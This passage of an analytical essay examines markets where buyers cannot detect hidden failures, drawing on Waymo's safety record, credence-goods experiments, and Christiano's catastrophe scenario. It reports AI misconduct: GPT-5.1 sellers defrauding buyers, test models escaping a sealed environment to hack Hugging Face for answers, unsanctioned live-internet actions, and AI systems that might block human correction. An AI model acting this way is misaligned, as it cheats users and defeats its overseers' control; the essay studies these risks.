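Rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's total, show the smallest improvement in the table. One would expect this if other drivers cause many of them, since a careful car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

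Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but outsiders have found much the same. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicate reports and incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Crash rates were 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

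IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage and the crash reports. Insurance claims are a useful check because people who want compensation have a reason to file whether or not the company reports the crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Together, these findings are strong evidence that the market leader's product is safer than the human driving it replaces, at least on the streets these studies cover.

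### A fault that came back on the freeway

These comparisons provide little evidence about freeway driving, where Waymo had its most embarrassing failures of 2026. IIHS excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study period, and Waymo's own benchmark covers only surface streets.

In May, Waymo paused freeway rides after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. In June it recalled more than 3,800 vehicles over at least 13 such incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). A recall of this kind is a software update. Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026).

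The fault recurred in early November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on a different freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, and noted that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

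Waymo then halted freeway rides in its other markets, though the order covered only California. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Waymo had not yet finished the remedy for closed lanes. Its cars were still off the freeways on 30 November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

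Waymo's cars also passed school buses with flashing red lights. The company updated its software in late 2025 to stop this, but most of the violations came after it said it had installed the fix. Federal investigators opened an inquiry in November into whether the update had failed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). So a company can know about a failure, have strong reasons to repair it and still not manage to. But because the violations were highly visible, outsiders could tell that the repair had not worked.

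The freeway ban also came much earlier in the course of a failure than the action against Cruise did. Waymo said the incidents behind the ban had caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV imposed the ban because of the risk to construction workers.

### Riders or regulators?

Robotaxi riders can learn very little about safety from their own trips, so customers choosing the safer product probably doesn't explain the rise of Waymo and the fall of Cruise. Someone who travels 1,000 miles a year by robotaxi would be in a crash involving an injury about once in 1,500 years at Waymo's rate, and about once in 265 years at the rate for human drivers. Nearly all riders would therefore notice no difference if a service were more than five times as dangerous.

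Many of the people robotaxis put at risk aren't riders. The woman whom the Cruise car dragged was a pedestrian, and a company that only had to please its passengers would have less reason to protect her. Liability can make the company pay for such harm, but through courts and insurers rather than through lost customers.

Public evidence can reveal robotaxi failures that riders cannot detect themselves. A crash has an identifiable victim, who may sue or speak to reporters. Bystanders also film robotaxis that misbehave. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that one driver's video of the Waymo at the police blockade spread widely on social media. Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report crashes, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, has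 done the same since 2021. A state that learns of a problem can withdraw a permit, which stops a whole fleet at once, far sooner than if customers lost confidence one by one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call regulation's role "small but helpful". Regulators did act lightly for most of this period, but "small" seems too weak for Cruise. The suspension ended its driverless rides in the state before customers had much chance to react, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call it a big part of the reason Cruise fell behind Waymo. General Motors then stopped funding Cruise for commercial reasons, so investors did respond, but only after a regulator had changed the company's prospects.

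There is little sign that riders punished Waymo for its recalls. The company opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston in August, two months after the June recall. In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Expansion reflects the company's plans as well as demand, and riders who stayed may have judged correctly that city trips were safe. Still, the November halt followed action by the DMV, not a loss of customers.

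Reputation probably matters more than this suggests, because it affects what regulators and voters will tolerate. After a Waymo allegedly killed a cat in San Francisco in 2025, people called for the company's cars to be taken off the road, and Semafor suggested that being responsible for a single human death could shut Waymo down. A company facing that threat has good reason to be careful before officials act. This may be why Waymo decided to stop using freeways outside California, though it may also have wanted to prevent similar bans elsewhere.

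But public attention is a rough guide to danger. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dark intersections to wait for confirmation from remote staff. Videos of the stalled cars spread and a city supervisor called for a hearing, although nobody was hurt and no Waymo crashed. Slotkin, who has argued publicly for driverless cars, complains that crashes with human drivers kill about 115 Americans on an average day and don't get such coverage. A company that makes repairs to avoid embarrassment will first fix what looks bad on video, which may not be what is most likely to kill someone.

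### Rare deaths, near misses and missing miles

Deaths are too rare to show much yet about whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, they would average 3 or 4 over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. By mid-2026, crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars had killed two people, and Slotkin reports that the Waymo was not at fault in either case. But if Waymo's cars had fatal crashes at the same rate as human drivers, they would still have two or fewer over that distance about a third of the time. The comparison is also loose, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Serious injuries are common enough to provide much better evidence.

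A company needs to drive about 240 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its fatal crash rate is below 1.25 per 100 million miles, and a smaller competitor would take longer to drive that far. Until it does, a flaw that kills only in unusual circumstances could remain in every car in its fleet without standing out in the statistics.

Near misses are more common than crashes and would give an earlier warning, but a crash-reporting rule doesn't cover a car that enters a closed lane and hits nothing. Outsiders learn of such an event if a worker, a police officer or another driver notices it, or if the company discloses it. Customers don't see the company's own logs, which would show many more near misses.

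The easiest gap to fix is the missing mileage data. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not how far their cars have driven, and of the companies IIHS examined, only Waymo volunteered its mileage. IIHS counted 10 crashes involving cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, that were serious enough for a person to report. Human drivers have about 4 such crashes per million miles, based on IIHS's results for Waymo. Ten crashes would be a poor record over 1 million miles but an excellent one over 50 million, and the public can't tell which figure is closer to Zoox's actual mileage.

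Researchers can partly work around missing mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every company that files reports. This comparison can show that a company has an unusual share of one kind of crash, but not whether its vehicles crash often.

Few riders are likely to know what each company publishes, so few can treat silence as a bad sign and choose a company that is more open. Tesla runs robotaxis in Texas but publishes less detail than Waymo. Slotkin wants the federal government to require every operator to report crash rates by mile and location, and to check them against police and insurance records. Under the present rules, a company with a poor record loses less by withholding its mileage than by publishing it.

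## Experiments on buyers who cannot judge quality

A robotaxi rider cannot tell from a few trips which of two companies is safer, and outsiders cannot tell either if one company withholds its mileage. Economists have long run experiments on markets where buyers cannot judge quality, and some have recently repeated them with AI systems as the sellers, the buyers or the products. The researchers know the true quality of everything on sale, so they can count the failures that buyers miss.

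Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can inspect before buying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they can judge after using it. Buyers of a credence good, such as a car repair or a medical treatment, may never learn whether they got what they needed. One AI product can belong to all three classes. Someone choosing a translation program can see in advance which languages it covers and will soon notice if it is slow, but may never learn that it mistranslated a clause in a contract.

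### Lemons and price premiums

George Akerlof made the best-known case for pessimism in a 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound AI product is worth $10 to a buyer and costs $8 to provide, while a flawed one is worth $4 and costs $2. Buyers know that half the products are flawed but can't tell which, so they will pay at most $7. Sellers of sound products can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave, and buyers will then pay at most $4. If fewer than a third of the products were flawed, buyers would pay more than $8 and the sellers of sound products would stay.

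Akerlof's buyers at least know how common flawed products are. If they wrongly believed that nearly every product was sound, they would keep paying close to $10. A flawed product would then earn its seller almost $8 and a sound one less than $2, and nothing in the sales figures would look wrong.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explain how a market can sustain quality even if no court enforces it. A seller who cheats loses future sales, which deters cheating only if the price is far enough above cost to make those sales worth keeping. Klein and Leffler also treat advertising as a sign of reliability, because a seller who loses its customers also loses the value of its advertising.

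The detection rate determines how large the premium must be. Let m be an honest seller's profit per quarter, s the extra profit from cutting quality for one quarter, r the quarterly interest rate and d the detection rate. If buyers leave for good once they catch the seller, cutting quality gains s but puts future profits worth m/r at risk with probability d. Honesty pays when dm/r is greater than s, or

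m > rs/d.

With interest at 2 percent a quarter and a detection rate of 0.5, an honest profit of 4 percent of s is enough. The honest profit has to exceed s at a detection rate of 0.02, and 20 times s at a rate of 0.001. Competition has two opposite effects. Rivals give dissatisfied buyers somewhere to go, but they also push prices down, and a seller with a thin margin loses little when its customers leave.

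### A game about repairs

The standard credence-goods experiment is a game with four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be major or minor, and only the sellers can tell which. Solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. A minor treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only minor problems, while a major treatment costs 6 and solves both kinds. Sellers post a price for each treatment, and a buyer who chooses a seller must accept whatever treatment and bill that seller gives them. Buyers who stay out of the market receive 1.6.

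A seller can undertreat (give the minor treatment for a major problem), overtreat (give the major treatment for a minor problem) or overcharge (give the minor treatment and bill for the major one). At any posted price for the major treatment, the seller earns 4 more by giving the minor treatment and charging for the major one. Buyers who expect this know the seller will solve their problem only half the time, so a visit is worth 5 minus the major price. They will pay at most 3.4, and since prices are whole numbers, competition leads to a price of 3.

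A liability rule requires the seller to solve the problem, so the seller has to spend 6 on a major problem and can no longer save 4 by undertreating it. The seller still overcharges buyers with minor problems, but that only moves money from buyer to seller. Under another rule, verifiability, buyers can see which treatment they got, so the seller has to charge the matching price. If the seller makes the same profit on both treatments, it has no reason to choose the wrong one.

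| Rule | Predicted price | Buyer earns | Seller earns | Total for four buyers and four sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiability | 3 for minor, 7 for major | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | 5 | 5 | 1 | 24 |

Buyers in this game can notice undertreatment, because they still have the problem afterwards. But if they can't tell which seller they dealt with, they can't trace the failure, so it counts as undetected in the sense used so far. Some versions of the game let buyers recognize sellers from one round to the next, which gives each seller a reputation with its own customers. In theory this should not help when everyone knows which round is the last. Sellers have no reason to be honest in that round, so buyers expect fraud in it whatever happened before. Sellers then have no reason to be honest in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to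 every earlier round.

### People and GPT-5.1 in the same market

Dulleck and colleagues ran the game with 936 people. Liability had a crucial effect on how much of the possible gain buyers and sellers achieved, while verifiability had at best a minor effect and reputation had little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it made the market more efficient only when sellers were liable.

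Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play every seller and buyer in the same game. Each agent was told that the others were also AI agents. In single-round markets with no extra rule, buyers never approached sellers with no stated objective. Those sellers asked too much and planned to undertreat and overcharge everyone. With liability, every buyer took part, but sellers charged 8 instead of the 5 that theory predicts, so a buyer kept only 2 of the gain and the seller about 4.

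Erlei and Meub then ran 16-round markets without liability. Sellers soon cut their prices and most buyers entered, but the fraud continued. The table compares sellers who had no stated objective with the people in the earlier experiment.

| Competitive market | Price paid, people | Price paid, GPT-5.1 | Major problems undertreated, people | Major problems undertreated, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
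| No extra rule | 5.35 | 4.66 | 73% | 100% |
| Reputation | 5.80 | 4.63 | 64% | 87% |
| Verifiability | 5.19 | 2.70 | 53% | 100% |
| Reputation and verifiability | 5.58 | 2.89 | 36% | 99% |

Among people, verifiability and reputation together halved undertreatment. In these competitive markets, people achieved 34 percent of the possible gains with verifiability alone, up from 13 percent, which seems more than minor. Human sellers were more honest than the theory predicts without verifiability, but less honest than it predicts with verifiability, when it expects no undertreatment at all. GPT-5.1 sellers hardly responded to the rules, and the figures conflict on whether reputation made them overcharge more or less.

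The AI buyers were part of the problem because they looked mainly at price. When sellers were instructed to maximize their own profit and buyers could recognize them, the average price was 4.1 and sellers undertreated virtually every major problem. Buyers still took part 78 percent of the time, although a visit was worth about 0.9 to them and staying out was worth 1.6. They had the information they needed to drop these sellers but didn't use it. Under verifiability, the same kind of seller came to list the major treatment for less than the 6 it cost, so an honest repair would have lost money. Competition had removed the profit margin that, in Klein and Leffler's argument, gives a seller a reason to be honest.

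The AI buyers also tended to choose the same seller. With no extra rule, sellers who had any customers served an average of 3.0 of the four buyers, compared with 1.5 among people. When buyers are this concentrated, one seller's hidden fault reaches most of them at once.

Changing one sentence in the sellers' instructions reduced undertreatment more than reputation or verifiability did. Sellers told to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer undertreated at most 5 percent of major problems, and those told to maximize the two players' total payoff undertreated at most 13 percent. But all sellers in a market had the same instruction, so the experiment could not show whether honest sellers would survive against selfish ones. Without verifiability, the sellers maximizing total payoff also lost money.

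Erlei and Meub's comparisons of total earnings are less reliable than their figures on prices and undertreatment. Under the experiment's rules, half of all problems should be minor, so total earnings cannot average more than 12 per round if sellers undertreat every major problem. The self-interested sellers in the basic market undertreated virtually every major problem, yet total earnings there were about 15. More than half of the problems in those runs were probably minor, and this kind of imbalance may also explain some of the reported differences in earnings between markets.

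In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), human buyers in a single round without liability were less willing to approach an AI seller than a human one. Erlei then let human sellers hand their decisions to an AI and choose its objective. When buyers could see that objective, sellers who chose to maximize the total gain outperformed both selfish AI sellers and human sellers, and the market became very efficient without any other rule. This improvement disappeared when the objective was unclear to buyers.

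This is good evidence that competition can reward honesty among AI sellers when buyers can see a seller's motive before choosing. Seeing the motive makes a credence good more like a search good. Outside a laboratory, a company could announce one objective and train its model on another. Erlei suggests that regulation may be necessary to make such statements more than "cheap talk".

### Liability when failures are hard to prove

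Liability worked so well in these experiments partly because the rules prevented sellers from leaving a problem unsolved, so nobody had to enforce it. A real court can act only if someone notices the failure, traces it to the seller and proves it.

In the repair game, undertreating a major problem saves the seller 4. If the buyer has probability q of proving this and then collects damages D, honesty is more profitable for the seller only when qD exceeds 4. With damages of 10, the full value of the lost repair, q must exceed 0.4. If q is 0.02, damages must exceed 200, or 20 times what the buyer lost. Penalties that large can backfire if courts sometimes punish honest sellers by mistake, for the same reason that Lo and Zhao's model has an upper bound.

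### Choosing among AI systems with an imperfect label

Disclosure is meant to help buyers before they choose. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 330 people. Each person made 30 yes-or-no decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent, and each correct answer earned 30 coins.

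Depending on the condition, 3, 6 or 9 of the ten systems were bad, and participants did not know how many. Without disclosure, they saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score, which was low for two thirds of the bad systems but high for the other third. Full disclosure added a rating of each system's data quality, which exposed all the bad ones. The researchers tested full disclosure only with 9 bad systems.

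The middle columns of the table follow from the design, and the last gives the measured benefit of partial disclosure.

| Bad systems in ten | Chance that a randomly chosen system is right | Chance that a high-scoring system is right | Extra coins per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8.0 (not significant) |

At best, partial disclosure gave people a little over one more correct answer in ten. It changed which AI system they picked, but not how often they used one. It also became less useful as bad systems became more common, because a high score is then weaker evidence that a system is good. When nine in ten systems are bad, three of the four high-scoring systems are bad.

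Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55 percent of the time on their own. With no or partial disclosure, participants used AI too little when most systems were good, handing over only about 60 percent of decisions, and too much when nine in ten were bad, still handing over about a third. Participants earned 91 more coins per ten decisions with full disclosure than with none. But even when they could see that a reliable system was available, they used AI for only 58 percent of decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins over the whole experiment.

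Real buyers of a credence good would probably do worse than the participants, who learned after every decision whether the answer had been right. Even with that feedback, the participants' estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved over 30 decisions. The bad systems were also right much less often than a coin toss would have been, while a commercial product with a hidden fault may be right almost as often as a sound one.

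The experiment also left out how sellers would respond. Suppose that six of the ten systems are bad and that developers learn to get a high score for four of them instead of two. A high-scoring system would then be right only 52.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than a person working alone. The developers who tailored models to Chatbot Arena had a similar incentive. A disclosure rule needs a measure that is hard to raise without improving the product. Crash reporting for robotaxis comes closer to meeting that need, but without mileage it is only partial disclosure.

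### A theorem about competing providers

The sellers in these markets have so far mostly wanted the same thing, their own profit. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic result for AI providers with different goals. It proves that competition between them can serve a user well even if no single provider shares the user's interests.

In one example, a doctor consults AI models made by two drug companies. Each model's objective is the patient's health plus a bonus of 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its own company's drug. The average of the two objectives is the patient's health plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses. This constant doesn't affect which choice is best, so the biases cancel as long as both companies take part.

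In general, let u be the user's payoff for each action in each state of the world, and let U₁, U₂ and so on be the providers' payoffs. The theorem assumes that some set of weights, none of them negative and adding up to 1, makes

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c

differ from u by no more than ε, where c is a constant. Mathematicians describe this as the user's interests lying close to the "convex hull" of the providers' interests. Nobody needs to know the weights, so long as they exist.

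In the version closest to a market, each provider first commits to how its model will converse. The user then works out how well each model would serve her and uses only the best one. In a Nash equilibrium, no provider can do better by changing only its own model. In every such equilibrium, the user gets at least V* − 2ε, where V* is what a provider that fully shared her interests would give her.

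Suppose the user gets V, which is less than V*. Any provider could win her over by behaving as the perfectly aligned provider would. In equilibrium no provider gains by doing this, so each provider's current payoff is at least as high as it would be under the aligned behaviour. The same is then true of the weighted average of their payoffs. Since that average is within ε of the user's own payoff in both cases, V + ε must be at least V* − ε, so V is at least V* − 2ε.

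Some evidence supports the assumption. Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios under 100 rewordings of one prompt. Measured against a target set of ratings, the best weighted combination had about 52 percent less squared error than the ratings from the best single wording. For film ratings, the reduction was 71 to 75 percent. The film test is stronger evidence because its target came from real viewers. In the moral test, GPT-4.1 mini also supplied the target, so any fault the model shows under every prompt would have counted as agreement.

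### What the user has to be able to do

The proof depends on the user switching to a better model whenever a provider offers one. She must therefore be able to judge how well each model would serve her, draw correct conclusions from its answers, and act on them. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that these are strong assumptions and want protocols that do not rely on "computationally implausible behavior".

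A buyer of a credence good can't tell whether one model's advice is better than another's, so a provider gains nothing by improving it, and the argument fails at its first step. The theorem is best read as describing what competition could achieve once buyers have a way to detect quality, such as independent testing.

Its providers also differ from ordinary companies because they care about what the user ends up doing and get no reward for being chosen. A seller who saves money by cutting quality has a motive much closer to the one in the repair game.

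Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, show that when there are many users, a similar guarantee holds for all of them if providers can offer each one a different model. The guarantee can fail if each provider has to offer everyone the same model, as with downloadable weights. In their counterexample, each of two providers would like to inform one user but cares more about keeping the other user uninformed. Any useful model would inform both users, so in one equilibrium neither provider reveals anything.

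The model leaves out a drawback of personalization. Users often discover faults by comparing experiences, which is harder when everyone has a different AI model.

### Failures that all providers share

Shared failures leave the theorem true but can make its guarantee very weak. Suppose both drug companies also gain when doctors prescribe more drugs than patients need, and this adds between 0 and 0.3 to each model's payoff. Every weighted average of the payoffs includes the same addition, so no choice of weights can cancel it. The best constant is the midpoint, 0.15, which makes ε equal to 0.15, and the user could lose as much as 0.3 without contradicting the theorem. A tendency to flatter users, if every chatbot had it, would have the same effect.

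Ignorance that providers share harms users in a different way, because the theorem compares the user's result with what she would get from a perfectly aligned provider that has the same information as the real ones. In the version with many users, the comparison uses only information that all the providers share. If none of them knows that a drug harms patients with a rare condition, the aligned provider doesn't know it either. The theorem's guarantee can then hold even though the user gets dangerous advice.

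More providers help if their errors are independent. Collina and colleagues show that if each provider aims at the user's interests and misses at random, the average of many providers comes close to those interests. With 10 possible actions and 10 states of the world, by their formula it takes 415 independent providers to be 95 percent sure that ε is at most 0.1. A well-chosen weighting might need far fewer, but no number is enough if every provider makes the same mistake. The coding agents that Bai and colleagues tested shared many security holes, probably because they all ran on one model. An eighth agent framework built on that model would have done little to protect customers.

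## From undetected failures to catastrophe

None of the failures described so far threatened a whole society. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who made the rival prediction about air conditioners, describes how failures of this kind might eventually threaten one.

In the first part of his essay, Christiano distinguishes goals that people can measure quickly from goals they can't. Trial and error is a good way to find out how to persuade a voter, but not how to help that voter work out whom to support. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so he expects society to keep getting better at reaching measurable goals while progress on the others lags. A police force judged by complaints and by how safe people feel would eventually do best by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures.

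For a while people notice such problems and improve the measures. Later the fixes become too complicated for people to work out, so they hand them to systems that also pursue something easy to measure. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but they can't agree on what, partly because they really are getting richer. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. In the end humans can no longer influence where society is going.

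In terms of undetected failure, the argument has four steps:

1. Undetected failures persist.
2. Many deployments have the same failures.
3. The harm accumulates, or many systems fail at once.
4. Correction comes too late.

Filtering is enough for the first step, as is Wentworth's point that trial and error cannot fix failures nobody sees. Competition contributes to the second step when buyers choose the same product or developers copy a popular one, but overlap also depends on how developers build their systems. The third step is about the kind of harm, which market selection does not determine. Competition matters to the fourth step if it discourages companies from testing or countries from slowing down, but that doesn't make the damage irreversible. Someone can therefore accept this account of markets and still reject Christiano's conclusion.

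### Errors that every product makes

A customer can escape one product's failure by switching to another, unless the others fail on the same case. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how often competing systems fail together. It used predictions made between 2020 and 2022 by commercial systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others, with three systems for each of three tasks and eleven datasets in all. The table shows four of the datasets. The third column is the product of the three systems' error rates, which is how often all three would fail together if their errors were independent.

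| Task and dataset | Best system's error rate | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (EXPW) | 27.2% | 3.6% | 18.1% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Positive or negative texts (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% |

Often, both rivals also made about half of the best system's errors. Some of this overlap can occur without a shared flaw, because a noisy recording is hard for any system, and a wrong label in the dataset would make three correct systems look wrong. Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for difficulty, since what is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another. They had no trouble labelling a sample of the faces that all three systems had misread.

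Their result on improvements is more directly relevant to competition. When a system improved, items that both rivals had missed made up 27 percent of its earlier errors but, on average, only 10 percent of the errors it corrected. In one year Amazon's system corrected 303 of its errors on the WAIMAI texts, none of which Baidu and Google had both made. Developers may find a fault most easily when a rival's product doesn't have it, but the shared errors may also be harder to fix. The data can't separate the two explanations.

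Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. With four options, random wrong choices would match a third of the time. Models matched more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, or if they were individually more accurate. The more accurate models may simply pick wrong answers that are nearly right. Still, a company that uses one model to check another's work gets less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

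The second step therefore has good support for ordinary errors, but none of these studies measured whether the shared errors were dangerous.

### Would smaller harms come first?

A common reply to the third step is that a failure big enough to cause a catastrophe will usually cause smaller, visible harms first, which give people time to act. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes some examples from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sealed environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into the company Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. In August, the UK's AI Security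 Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs.

These incidents fit the pattern described in the reply. None did substantial harm, and they alerted companies and governments to a danger that could have done much more.

Having many customers is less useful for finding a fault that does nothing until conditions change. Waymo's cars all handled dark traffic lights in the same overcautious way, but this became obvious only when a power cut darkened many of San Francisco's lights at once. If a fault appears only in conditions that have a 5 percent chance of arising in any year, the chance that it stays hidden for three years is 0.95³, or about 86 percent. A thousand times as many customers won't lower that chance if they all face the same conditions, and when the conditions do change, every copy fails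 together. Lo and Zhao's model suggests that such shared failures can favour helpful systems afterwards, but only if people know which ones to restore.

The second part of Christiano's essay describes a catastrophe of this sort. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack pushes some automated systems into situations unlike their training, and their failures make the disturbance worse, causing more systems to fail. He adds that people who are good at fixing small failures may never get a medium-sized warning. But his account also assumes that some AI systems seek influence for themselves, which is a much stronger assumption than that they have ordinary hidden faults.

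Slow or diffuse harms can also occur without any warning that people recognize. If a chatbot made millions of people slightly less willing to apologize, nobody could tell from any single quarrel that the chatbot had played a part.

### Ninety-nine years of leaded petrol

Leaded petrol caused harm that was widespread, slow and hard to trace. There were early warnings, although Wentworth used it as an example of damage that took decades to appear. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1922, and within a few years a group of workers at a New Jersey refinery fell ill. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that 80 percent of those affected had convulsions and five died. Production paused briefly and then resumed.

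Unlike the workers' poisoning, the effect of small doses on everyone else was not obvious. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. He also told a government hearing that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognize the condition in someone who had inhaled the lead. Mielke (2018) quotes both warnings in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* and notes that before the 1940s nobody could measure small enough amounts of lead to study its effect at these doses properly.

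Drivers had no reason to complain about leaded gasoline, since their engines ran better on it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first proposed limits on health grounds in 1972, with few published studies to support them, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. The agency required companies to start removing the lead in 1975. Angrand and colleagues attribute the removal to evidence that exhaust was poisoning children and to the discovery that lead ruined catalytic converters, which new cars needed to meet clean-air rules. Mielke attributes it to the converters. If Mielke is right, the harm to health, which was hard to see, was reduced because lead also caused damage to cars that was easy to see.

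The Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive for gasoline, also disputed the cause. In 1974 its employees published an article blaming house paint for nearly all the lead in the dirt around homes. Mielke's later soil surveys in Baltimore and Minnesota indicated that traffic was a major source.

Other countries took much longer. In 2002, 117 of them still used leaded petrol, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). UNEP and its partners campaigned for 19 years to end its use, despite resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers. Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021, 99 years after leaded petrol went on sale.

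This history fits the first three steps well. The failure persisted, almost all petrol contained lead by the 1970s, and lead built up in soil and in people's bodies. Angrand and colleagues attribute millions of premature deaths to leaded petrol, which many people would call a catastrophe. Correction came very late, but it worked. In the late 1970s, nearly 80 percent of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. By the early 1990s, fewer than 5 percent did.

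So delay alone does not lead to Christiano's ending, in which people can no longer correct anything. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained why AI might be different. Once people have delegated most of the world's work to AI systems, those systems could block any attempt to reverse the change, and nearly all of them would want to. Lead producers also resisted the removal of lead from petrol, but their product could not act on its own. Christiano's argument depends on the aims and power of AI systems, and a market that overlooks hidden faults need not produce systems with such aims.

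AI may also leave less time to find a fault before it reaches many users. If a product's user base doubles every six months and a fault takes two years to surface, the product will have 16 times as many users when someone finds the fault as when it first appeared.

### Tests that fall behind

Developers can test a system for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, before they release it, instead of waiting for harm to reveal them. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how such testing can fall behind.

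The model places danger on a single scale. For each level u, the tests have a sensitivity r(u), which measures how readily they reveal that a system has reached that level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test reveals. If a system's true level is y and the level that should trigger action is y*, the probability that the tests miss the crossing is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

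On a scale from 0 to 10 with the trigger at 5, if sensitivity is 0.5 at every level, the chance that the tests have still missed the crossing when the system reaches 10 is e^(−2.5), or 8 percent. If sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built the harder tests, the chance is e^(−0.9), or 41 percent. Making the easier tests four times as sensitive reduces the chance to 9 percent, but only because the trigger lies within the range they cover. With the trigger at 8, the chance would be 82 percent however good the easier tests were.

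Bova and colleagues then suppose that competition to release first leads companies to spend less and less on new tests. Their earlier tests keep the estimates of danger accurate for a while. Then the systems outgrow those tests, and the estimates fall far below the real danger. A good record up to that point could persuade people that they understand the danger well.

Bova and colleagues assumed, rather than showed, that competition reduces this spending. They based the assumption on earlier models of technology races and some limited evidence, such as the short time that developers gave outside evaluators, and they expect it to hold where no third party does the testing. Their model also assumes that tests never raise a false alarm, and they acknowledge that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is counterevidence, since the company was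 under intense competition but still ran tests that found a problem and acted on the results.

### Insurers who would rather not cover it

If developers test too little, independent auditors and insurers might do the testing, because both can profit from finding hidden faults. Insurers have done this before. Fire insurers founded the association that writes much of America's fire code, and car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which checked Waymo's safety record.

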